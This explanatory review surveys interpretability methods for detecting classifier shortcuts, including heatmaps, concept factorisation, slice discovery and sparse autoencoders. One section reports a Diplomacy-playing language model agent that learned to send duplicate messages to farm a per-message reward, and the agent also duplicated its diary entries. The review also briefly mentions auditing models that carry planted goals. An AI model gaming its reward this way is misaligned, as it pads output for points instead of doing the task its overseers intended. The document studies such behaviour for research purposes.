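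Heatmaps did better in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). In one experiment, a model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants studied 15 pictures with the model's answers. After every five, they predicted its answers to new pictures without seeing heatmaps. In the last round, people who had studied without heatmaps were right 63% of the time, compared with 84% for people who had studied with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that Adebayo and colleagues did not test. SmoothGrad also helped significantly.

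This is evidence that a heatmap can teach people a rule they didn't know. But the conditions were favourable because the model was wrong on half of the pictures, so participants saw many cases where the background and the animal pointed to different answers. An engineer with ordinary test data may have hardly any such cases. Colin and colleagues also tested a model that confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no heatmap method helped. They suspect this is because heatmaps show only which parts of a picture the model used, and both animals have ears and a snout in the same places. Background blur poses a similar problem, since even a perfect heatmap would only highlight the background.

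### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than these results suggest. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier had to identify which group a model belonged to from a single explanation. They trained it on explanations of 70 models from each group and tested it on explanations of the remaining 60 models.

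The reasoning comes from information theory. If $P_1$ is the distribution of explanations from flawed models and $P_0$ the distribution from clean ones, the lowest average error that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{JS}(P_0, P_1)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical, in which case the classifier can only guess, and 1 if they do not overlap. The classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so the published score is their accuracy, where 50% is chance.

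The pictures were simple computer-generated shapes, and the planted cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture. On flat shapes, heatmaps gave accuracies of 72% to 83%, and influential training pictures gave 80% to 89%. On three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps gave 99% to 100%. Concept-based explanations did worst in most cases, though always better than chance.

Most surprisingly, the classifier could still identify whether a model was flawed from a single heatmap when the picture lacked the cue and came from a class unrelated to it. For pictures of three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could have used. Learning the shortcut seems to have changed how the models processed even unrelated pictures.

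They also criticise the similarity scores. In a test of whether artificial heatmaps showed a known cue, the similarity score was 1.000 for perfect heatmaps and 0.965 for pure noise, while their own measure gave 82% and 51%. But Adebayo and colleagues had found similarities close to zero for random images, so the two teams presumably calculated or scaled the score differently. Their stronger criticism is that scores for heatmaps and concepts can't be compared because they have different units.

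None of this gives the engineer a method, because the classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models with exactly this cue and 70 without it, and anybody who can train those models already knows the cue. Cardozo and colleagues measure whether the explanations contain information about the flaw, not whether somebody with a single model can extract it. A more useful detector would learn from many different planted cues and then recognise a model with a new one. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each cue, so their results don't show whether this would work.

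### Do these results apply to clustering?

These studies judge explanations one at a time, while SpRAy compares all the heatmaps of a class. This removes one obstacle, because the engineer no longer has to choose a picture that contains the cue. If a fifth of the pictures have a tag, for example, some of the clustered heatmaps will come from tagged pictures. This works only if her pictures contain the same confound as the training data and some pictures in the class lack it.

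Pooling heatmaps does not fix flaws in the individual heatmaps. If they barely respond to a blur, clustering may find little, although Cardozo and colleagues' results leave open that an algorithm could use patterns that people can't see. Pooling could also make false alarms worse. If a clean model's heatmaps highlight any visible tag, the tagged pictures may form a neat cluster even though the model ignores the tag. This did not happen with the PASCAL VOC network that ignored the horse tag, but that was one network, explained with layer-wise relevance propagation, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test. The map used to display the clusters can also create spurious groups. Delzer and Bender found that UMAP, an alternative to t-SNE, often split one large group into several, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many strategies to expect.

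SpRAy did badly in one direct test with a planted cue. *This looks more like that* (2021) tested it on a network that compares pictures with learned prototypes. When 20% of the training data contained the planted artefact, SpRAy put almost all the pictures into one cluster, and its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect separation, was at most 0.08. Algorithms that jointly cluster several heatmaps of each picture scored up to 0.98. The heatmaps therefore contained the information needed to separate the pictures, and SpRAy seems to have failed because of how it combined them.

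More recent work has mostly given the method some knowledge of the cue:

- Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average the heat inside named parts of a picture, such as "mane" or "watermark", and pool the results over many pictures. This can catch a watermark that moves around, which they expect SpRAy to split into several clusters. But a cue that the segmentation software doesn't pick out and name gets no row in the table. In one demonstration, the names came from a list that ChatGPT proposed and the researchers edited.
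- In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the researchers planted a coloured patch in pictures of dogs, then looked for it by explaining pictures of ships to which they had added the same patch.
- *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) is closer to clustering, because it groups pictures by maps of how much each region contributes to the shortcut. The approach it builds on uses a second model trained on the sensitive attribute and a third with reduced bias, so somebody has to name the attribute first.

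The audio experiments by Bolaños and colleagues come closest to the engineer's situation, because they included clean classifiers and did not start from a list of concepts, but they did not cluster heatmaps. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, which does cluster heatmaps, but they had no clean models on which to count false alarms.

None of these studies tests clustering the way Adebayo and colleagues tested single explanations, by having people who haven't been told the cue judge both flawed and clean models. We still don't know how often such people would find a shortcut from heatmap clusters, or see one that isn't there.

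## Can a classifier's internal concepts be extracted and checked for shortcuts?

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a classifier used to reach its answer, but that isn't always enough to explain the answer. One ImageNet classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) split the classifier's activations into recurring parts and found two that had driven this decision. One usually responds to dirt, and the other to ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

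This suggests that an investigator could also search for shortcuts by extracting the concepts a classifier uses, without listing any beforehand, and then checking whether it should use them.

### Splitting activations into parts

Fel and colleagues start with the pictures that the classifier assigned to one class. They include its mistakes, because a selection of correct answers could hide a bias. They cut the pictures into crops, enlarge each crop to full size, and record the network's activation for it. This gives a table $A$ with one row per crop and one column per neuron. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones:

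$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0, \quad W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, which at this stage is just a list of neuron values that recurs across crops. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. The algorithm adjusts $U$ and $W$ to make the squared difference between $A$ and $UW^\top$ as small as possible, usually changing one while holding the other fixed.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the algorithm has found two concepts, $(4, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 3, 1)$. A crop with the activation $(8, 3, 3)$ then contains two units of the first concept and one of the second. Because no number may be negative, concepts can only add up. The algorithm can't describe a crop as a lot of sea minus some sky, which would be hard to picture. This restriction requires a layer whose activations are never negative, which many networks have.

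To illustrate a concept, the researchers sort the crops by their values in its column of $U$ and look at the top ones. If they all show waves, the concept probably relates to the sea. The crops must be small enough to contain mainly one thing, but large enough for a person to recognise it.

People seem to learn more from these concepts than from heatmaps, at least in easy cases. Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment in which participants had to discover that a model told huskies from wolves by the background. In the last round, participants who had studied with concepts correctly predicted 95.5% of the model's answers, compared with 84% for those who had studied with Grad-CAM heatmaps. But concepts didn't help with the model that confused kit foxes and red foxes, where participants scored 49% with concepts and 59% without any explanation. This is disappointing, because knowing what evidence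 the model used should have helped.

### One step towards the right answer

The factorisation produces a set of concepts but doesn't indicate which ones are shortcuts. Vitry and colleagues rank them with the correction step mentioned earlier. For each picture that the classifier got wrong, the full procedure is:

1. Express the picture's activation $a$ in terms of the concepts, and note which ones are active, meaning that their amount is above zero.
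2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's error $L$ with respect to the activation, and take one step that reduces the error. The network's weights stay the same:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

3. Set any negative entries of $a'$ to zero and express the result in terms of the same concepts.
4. Record which concepts the step switched on or off.

The step is large ($d$ is 20,000), because the ranking became more reliable as the researchers increased it. They then count the changes separately for the two kinds of error. For the class "waterbird", a false negative is a waterbird that the classifier missed, and a false positive is a landbird that it called a waterbird. Each concept gets

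$$E_{\text{FN}} = \frac{\text{times added} - \text{times removed}}{\text{false negatives}}, \qquad E_{\text{FP}} = \frac{\text{times removed} - \text{times added}}{\text{false positives}}$$

and its bias score is the average, $S = \tfrac{1}{2}(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}})$.

For example, a classifier might miss 20 waterbirds and mistake 10 landbirds for waterbirds. If the step adds a sea concept to 15 of the missed waterbirds and removes it from one, $E_{\text{FN}}$ is 0.7. If it removes the concept from six of the landbirds and adds it to none, $E_{\text{FP}}$ is 0.6. The score is 0.65, above the threshold of 0.55 at which Vitry and colleagues flag a concept.

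The reasoning assumes that an image of a waterbird the classifier missed still shows enough of the bird's body. If reeds hide most of the bird, the correction might add bird features instead, making a legitimate concept look suspicious. On average, this doesn't seem to have been a big problem in the Waterbirds data, where the bird concept examined changed much less than the sea concept.

### Three shortcuts with an answer key

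Vitry and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which a known cue matched the label in 95% of training examples. In Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit usually has its own colour. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The researchers selected portraits from CelebA so that blond hair and gender were strongly linked.

The ranking worked well on Waterbirds. In concepts that scored above 0.55, background made up more than 80% of the top crops on average. Landbird crops showed dense vegetation, and waterbird crops showed open water.

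The researchers then subtracted the flagged concepts from each activation and let the classifier finish its computation. As a control, they also suppressed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land.

| Pictures | Unchanged classifier | Flagged concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
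| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST, three audit sets | 31.2% | 15.0% to 30.4% | 4.6% to 19.1% |

The gain on Waterbirds is good evidence that the classifier used the flagged concepts and that they hurt its performance. The gain on CelebA is less certain, because the results for random concepts varied enormously between runs. The shortcut remains in both cases. Methods that retrain a classifier with labels for the cue reach 87% to 93% on Waterbirds, although those figures come from a larger network.

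The flagged CelebA concepts matched gender only weakly. Their crops showed hair length, lips, eye make-up, foreheads and dark backgrounds. These may be local stand-ins for gender, which is spread over too many parts of a face for one crop to capture. That would explain why suppressing them helps. An investigator who didn't already suspect gender would have to infer it from these separate features.

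Suppression didn't help on Colored MNIST, even though it looks like the easiest of the three. The flagged concepts matched the colours, but the network had probably mixed colour with digit shape so closely that removing one damaged the other. No run flagged a concept for the digit nine, whose usual colour was grey. The researchers suspect that the network treated grey as a default and barely encoded it. A method that looks for active concepts could easily miss a shortcut whose cue is the absence of something.

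The method also falsely flagged one or two concepts on average in a network trained on randomly coloured digits, which had no colour shortcut. Suppressing these concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 88% to 82% or 76%, depending on the audit set. None of them scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have excluded them. But the researchers chose their threshold of 0.55 by checking scores against known shortcuts, which somebody auditing an unfamiliar model can't do.

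### When no picture breaks the shortcut

The method needs no labels for the shortcut, but it does need the right answer for every picture in the audit set, and the classifier must get some of them wrong. If every waterbird in the set is on water and every landbird is on land, a classifier that relied entirely on the background would get them all right, leaving no errors to count in either fraction of the bias score. A few errors might remain for other reasons, such as blur, but they would reveal little about the classifier's reliance on the background.

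The factorisation would still produce a sea concept, because it doesn't use errors. Someone who looked through all the concepts might suspect it, but the ranking would give them no reason to look at it first.

Vitry and colleagues saw a milder version of this on Colored MNIST. When the audit set had the same link between digits and colours as the training data, only about one picture in twenty broke that link. High scores still pointed to colour, but less reliably than with other audit sets.

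They suggest using stress tests or pictures from a different source to provoke more errors. This is sensible, but it's hard to design a stress test for an unknown cue, and pictures from a different source can lack the cue entirely. A horse classifier tested only on photographs without the photographer's tag might miss many horses, but there would be no crops from which to build a tag concept. The audit set has to include some pictures that contain the cue and others that break its link with the class.

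### Strong connections between concepts that rarely occur together

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, avoid the need for errors by looking at how concepts connect inside a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and processes them as tokens. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate part of the network's computation. It has a dictionary of features, each of which reads from one layer and writes to later ones. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

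$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} d_{s,l},\; e_t \Big\rangle$$

where $d_{s,l}$ is the direction that $s$ writes to layer $l$, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads, and the sum covers the layers between them. The connections stay the same whatever picture the network receives.

To find shortcuts for a class, the researchers took the feature that contributes most to the class's score and looked for earlier features that connect to it strongly but are seldom active with it in pictures of that class. They took these pictures from three collections to reduce the effect of any one collection's biases. In a network trained on ImageNet, the method picked out graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird".

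To check whether the connections matter in general, Chen and colleagues fixed the ten features most strongly connected to a class at their average values. Across 50 classes, the network's accuracy fell from 70% to 44%, but only to 66% when they chose the features at random. This result supports the map of connections, but it doesn't show whether graffiti alone can make the network answer "freight car".

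Chen and colleagues label a feature "causal" if it connects strongly to the class and often occurs with it. A shortcut that appears in nearly every picture of a class would therefore also be labeled causal. For example, the water under the boats in PASCAL VOC would probably pass as a legitimate part of a boat.

Chen and colleagues also removed a shortcut, but they had to know what it was already to sort the training pictures by background. They compared the features active on land backgrounds with those active on water backgrounds, and suppressed the features that the two sets didn't share. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%.

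Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, had also already found the graffiti and bird feeder shortcuts, in a much larger search of all thousand ImageNet classes. They multiplied each entry of a picture's last activation by its weight for the class, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which pictures of that class varied most. For each of the ten most promising directions, a person looked at the five training pictures furthest along it and a synthetic image generated to lie as far along it as possible. A direction was suspect if, for example, the synthetic image for "hummingbird" showed a feeder and no bird.

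This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 suspect cues remained across 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that showed a cue without the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled empty bird feeders as hummingbirds, and some photographs of bees on a feeder got the same label.

The collection includes cues that nobody had planted and that an earlier search of ImageNet had missed. Together with the photographs, these cues make the collection stronger evidence of discovery than the three benchmarks with an answer key. Making the synthetic images requires a network hardened against tiny malicious changes to its input, since an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise. However, many of the cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found in the hardened network also affected ordinary ones.

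### Concepts that start as words

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) starts with words, whereas all the methods above first produce a direction that a person must then name. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and writes text, produces 16 descriptions of each picture. CLIP then scores each description by how well it matches that picture compared with the other pictures in a batch of 1,300. A vague phrase such as "natural lighting" fits many pictures, so it scores badly. The researchers train the model to prefer its own high-scoring descriptions to its low-scoring ones, and repeat this for ten rounds.

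The model was trained on unlabelled pictures of plants and animals, then applied without changes to 29,967 images of skin lesions. Some of the benign lesions have coloured patches next to them, a shortcut that researchers had described years earlier. Without any hint about the patches, the model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch".

Next, Xiang and colleagues used these phrases to find and remove 6,463 training images. Of the flagged images, 95.5% contained a patch, and they included 83.4% of all images with patches. Xiang and colleagues then retrained a simple classifier on the remaining images and pasted patches onto malignant lesions that it had classified correctly. The patch caused an error in 59.9% of cases, down from 74.9% before the filtering, so the classifier still relied heavily on patches.

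More importantly, although the model generated the phrase for the cue without help, the researchers used known labels to pick it out from the other phrases. They grouped the phrases, ranked the groups by how well they identified images from the source known to contain patches, and kept the top ten. A dermatologist might well have noticed "orange circular marker" on the list without those labels, but Xiang and colleagues didn't test this.

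### A pattern in the data may not be in the model

A phrase like "green circular patch" describes a feature of the pictures, but a classifier trained on them may not depend on that feature. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) separately tests whether a phrase describes the data and whether the classifier depends on the feature it describes.

In the main task, the classifier has to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A language model reads batches of unlabeled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small piece of code that returns true or false. One pattern checks whether the second sentence contains a word such as "no" or "never", and another checks whether the two sentences share more than half their words.

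The language model generated 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. At this stage, the researchers examined only the data. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in one part of it and again in a separate part, then selected the ten best.

The first test of whether a classifier relies on a pattern uses examples where the label associated with the pattern is wrong, and checks whether the classifier gives that label unusually often. In the second test, a language model rewrites sentences to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label consistently falls, the classifier probably used the pattern. In a hand check of 100 rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

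| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 points | BERT and RoBERTa use it |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 points | BERT and RoBERTa use it |
| "And" or "but" in the first sentence, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradicts | 3.35 | 6.7 points | Only BERT uses it |
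| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither passes the test |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the pattern predicts the label in the data. BERT and RoBERTa are older language models that the researchers trained on this task. Although both learned from the same data, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used only six.

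Ravuru and Srivastava emphasise the last row, where the strongest pattern in the data fails the test on both models. But they had only 27 usable rewrites for it, so the test could easily have missed a real effect, and the average fall was close to that for negation, which passed. The three patterns that only BERT used are more convincing evidence for the same point, since RoBERTa's probabilities hardly changed when the researchers removed them.

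In a control test on film reviews, the method found words such as "terrible" and "superb" that predicted the label very well. When the rewrites removed these words but kept the opinion, the classifier's probabilities barely changed, and none of the 13 patterns tested counted as a shortcut. This is the right result, because these words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect.

The line between shortcuts and legitimate evidence is less clear in a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns involved words for a religion, race or sexual orientation, which is obviously undesirable. The method found these without demographic labels. But the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot", which many people would consider good evidence of toxicity.

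UNMASK can only find patterns that a short piece of code can express, so it cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style. Its best-known discoveries, shared words and negation, were already known from earlier research, so the language model that proposed them may well have been trained on text about them.

### Grouping the errors themselves

An older approach, slice discovery, looks for groups of inputs on which a model does badly. A shortcut often creates such a group. For example, some classifiers for collapsed lungs rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, so they do badly on untreated patients, who have no drain.

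*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers, using a network such as CLIP that gives matching pictures and text similar embeddings. It then clusters the inputs by their embeddings, their correct labels and the classifier's predictions, so that each cluster contains similar inputs with similar errors. It describes each cluster with the text whose embedding is closest to it.

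Domino is easy to apply because it doesn't require access to the classifier's activations. But its clusters reflect what CLIP represents as similar, which may not be what the classifier responded to. In 1,235 tests with known groups, Domino found the right group 36% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than earlier methods. Some of these groups came from a correlation like the one with chest drains, while others were rare or had many wrong labels.

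Newer versions cluster in different spaces. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts each class's average embedding so that the clusters depend more on an object's surroundings. It also has a vision-language model describe each cluster in five words. *CB-SLICE* (2026) clusters errors by the concepts that a model got wrong, but it requires a model built around labelled concepts, so it again needs a list of concepts.

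The naming study by Johnson and colleagues, described earlier, used groups from Domino and another algorithm, PlaneSpot. A description counted as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on new pictures that fitted the description than on the whole class. People were right 73% of the time with Domino's groups, 49% with PlaneSpot's and 35% with random errors, and only Domino was significantly better than random. Three people saw each group. All three gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for a quarter of the algorithms' groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

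An obvious theme didn't make a description more reliable, which Johnson and colleagues attribute to the way these algorithms select pictures. Suppose a model misses giraffes behind fences no more often than other giraffes. An algorithm that looks for similar errors can still collect 20 missed giraffes behind fences, and anyone who sees them will conclude that fences cause the errors.

The remedy is to look at the giraffes behind fences that the model did recognise. Several participants asked to see more pictures for this reason. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes a tool for this. It tries to find every example that fits a description, so that an investigator can measure the error rate on the whole group.

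## What have sparse dictionary features found that nobody asked about?

Vitry and colleagues described a bird classifier's activations with ten patterns, few enough for a person to look at every one. Language models handle a much wider range of subjects, so researchers who want to search them without a concept list use dictionaries with tens or hundreds of thousands of features. Most of those features are irrelevant to any given investigation, and it is hard to find the few that matter and distinguish them from features that seem relevant only by chance.

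### More features than neurons

The obvious way to search a language model is to look at its neurons one at a time. This usually fails because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. An activation $x$ is then a sum

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

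where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is how much of it is present, and $m$ is much larger than the number of neurons.

A layer with two neurons can represent three features using the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are evenly spaced around a circle. The simplest interpretation of the activation $(2, 0)$ is that only the first feature is active, with strength 2. But if all three features are equally active, they cancel out and the activation is $(0, 0)$, the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, which is plausible for text because any one sentence involves very few of the things a model knows about.

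A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from a large collection of activations. Its encoder computes how much of each feature is present, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

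$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activation. The second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, a dictionary with more directions than neurons could copy the activations in many ways, most of them meaningless. A common alternative, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ largest entries of $z$.

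Training a sparse dictionary doesn't name its features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical naming procedure on dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. A second language model read up to 15 passages that activated a feature most strongly and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions". A third model received only the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. Its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score.

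*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, a dictionary can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. No amount of training removes this limit. For example, a dictionary trained on pictures in which every horse has a tag, and nothing else does, could easily end up with a single feature for horses and tags.

### Poor detectors, but possibly good sources of ideas

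Peng and colleagues wrote their defence of these dictionaries after the dictionaries had performed poorly in two large evaluations. One used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on dictionary features did not beat those trained on the model's original activations. The other evaluation used 500 concepts. Asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than using a feature to detect it, and prompting a model to write about a concept worked better than steering it with a feature. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave dictionaries a lower priority.

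All of these tasks take a known concept as input, whereas Peng and colleagues recommend dictionaries for tasks where the concept is the output. They think it is unsurprising that the dictionary loses at detecting concepts, because its copy of an activation contains less information than the original.

They also argue that a feature's errors do less harm in discovery. Suppose a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks. An investigator can then label which headlines are about protests and count the clicks, without using the feature again. A feature that misses half the protest headlines would be a poor detector, but it could still lead an investigator to the right hypothesis.

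How good this defence is depends on whether dictionaries have really given people ideas they didn't have. Peng and colleagues list several successes:

- The larger of two versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".
- In data recording which chatbot answers people preferred, toxic answers often won, while answers that emphasised environmental sustainability often lost.
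- A model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before it began the second line, and interventions supported the explanation that it had planned the rhyme.
- When a model added 36 and 59, one active feature stood for sums of roughly 40 and 50, and another for a final digit of 5.

At least some of these findings were probably surprises, since it's hard to imagine anyone putting archaic spellings on a concept list. But none of the four is a learned goal. The first two describe text that models wrote or people judged. Of the four, the preference data comes closest to a shortcut, because a model trained on it could learn that toxicity is rewarded, but a pattern in the data may not be in the model. The other two do concern a model's internal computation, although the researchers had chosen the task and knew which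 moment to examine.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting shortcuts is still a significant challenge for interpretability methods. It notes that dictionaries often fail on data unlike their training data, though they may help find mislabelled examples. Researchers also use dictionaries to audit models with planted goals and to compare two models, which is how they found a "toxic persona" feature.

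### Removing gender from a job classifier

In an early experiment that applied dictionaries to a shortcut, Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. They built it on Pythia-70M, a tiny language model by current standards. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

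The researchers first looked for the dictionary features that the classifier depended on. The effect of a feature $f$ on an input $x$ is the change in the classifier's error $m$ when the feature is set to zero:

$$\text{effect}(f) = m(x \mid f = 0) - m(x)$$

Computing this separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. This left 67 features. They inspected each one by hand, using passages from a general collection of text, and judged 55 irrelevant to the job, for example because a feature promoted words associated with women. They removed those 55 and tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

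| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained further on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

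A match of 50% in the gender column means the output carries no information about gender. The people who chose features by reading examples did at least as well as a procedure that used gender labels. They couldn't do the same with individual neurons, because hardly any neuron made sense to them.

Gender and profession were perfectly correlated in the training biographies, so methods based on errors would have had few errors to use. The features could still be told apart because their examples came from general text, where gender and profession vary separately.

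This is a weak example of discovery, though, because Marks and colleagues had selected the biographies themselves and knew that gender was the shortcut when they inspected the features. Their method doesn't require that knowledge, but a fairer test would give the 67 features to somebody who had never seen how the data was put together. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) studies the same biographies with a faster method that needs fewer features, and researchers again picked out the gender-related features by hand.

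Marks and colleagues also ran a search without a starting question. They clustered passages by how Pythia-70M processed them and found the features behind thousands of clusters. One cluster involved continuing a sequence, such as predicting 4 after an earlier "A3". For this, the model combined a general feature for "the next item" with several narrower ones that recognise a particular earlier pattern. Earlier research had described both mechanisms, so this was mostly a rediscovery.

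### The agents that repeated themselves

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes in behaviour during training. The researchers trained a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent gained one point for each supply centre it won, lost one point for each it lost, and earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during the movement phases.

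The researchers ran transcripts of the playing model's games through a different model, Gemma 3, and used an existing dictionary of about 262,000 features for Gemma 3. They didn't examine the playing model's own activations, so the features describe the text of the games and can't show how that model chose its moves. For each feature, the researchers measured how strongly its activity in the playing model's own output was related to the training step. A language model labeled the leading candidates, rated how interesting they were, and grouped similar ones into "meta-features".

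One feature captured duplicate messages. This didn't surprise the researchers, since the agent earned a little for every message. While investigating by hand, however, they were surprised to find that the agent had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. They then tracked both behaviours with two features and confirmed the counts with an ordinary text search. Both behaviours became more frequent late in training.

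So a feature found the half that people might have predicted, while the researchers found the unexpected half by reading manually. The feature helped by giving them a reason to investigate, but anyone worried about the message reward could have searched the transcripts for repeated messages without a dictionary.

Yan and colleagues interpret the diary entries as a rewarded habit that spread to a similar action. This is plausible, but they did not train an agent without the message reward for comparison. The agent may have become more repetitive in general, especially since the training included no penalty for drifting from the original model.

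The feature search also produced some odder results, such as the agent adopting the persona of Napoleon and using royal titles. To check whether such descriptions were useful, the researchers showed a language model two excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. Giving it the description significantly improved its accuracy for 26 of 29 meta-features, but for only 9 of 20 single features. It also helped for 3 of 14 hypotheses that another language model wrote from summaries of the games.

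Results with people were much more mixed. Descriptions of meta-features improved accuracy in 7 of 12 cases, by up to 52 percentage points. One description, about diplomacy in foreign languages, lowered accuracy by 28 points, and several of the excerpts in that test contained no foreign language. Only one of the six hypotheses from summaries tested on people helped, although three developers of the game environment had earlier rated this kind the most helpful. Experts seem to be poor judges of which hypotheses are worth pursuing.

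### Eight hundred false leads

A large dictionary makes it easy to find something whether or not there is anything to find. Suppose an investigator compares texts from two versions of a model, using a dictionary of 16,384 features, and tests each feature at the usual 5% level. If the versions don't differ at all, she should still expect

$$16{,}384 \times 0.05 \approx 819$$

features to pass. With the dictionary from the Diplomacy study, she should expect about 13,100. Correlations between features don't change this average, although they can make the number vary a lot from one comparison to the next.

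The test still produces false positives when some features really differ. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 features, of which 100 really differ. Even if the test catches all 100, it also passes 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. The investigator then has 595 leads, 83% of them false, and a language model will supply a name for every one.

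The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{16{,}384} \approx 0.000003$$

At this threshold, the probability of one or more false leads is at most 5%, however the features are correlated. But a difference has to be about 4.7 standard errors from zero to pass, compared with about 2 for a single test, and a weak or rare cue can easily fall short. Carlson proposes a looser guarantee, which limits the probability of $k$ or more false leads. An investigator with time to check a few bad leads can set $k$ accordingly and miss fewer good ones.

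Many studies rank the features first and examine only the best. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how often each feature is active in the documents of two datasets, and has a language model condense the resulting features into distinct hypotheses. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), the researchers put the features on a common scale and compute the difference between the two classes of text:

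$$\Delta_\phi = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Z_\phi \mid Y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[Z_\phi \mid Y = 0]\,\big|$$

Here $Z_\phi$ is the rescaled activity of feature $\phi$ and $Y$ is the class. They keep between 16 and 256 features with the largest differences and fit a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. When features are duplicates, such as ten that all respond to negation, the regression tends to keep only one or two. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) builds on a hypothesis-generation method that selects features in a similar way, then names each one by contrasting texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't activate it at all.

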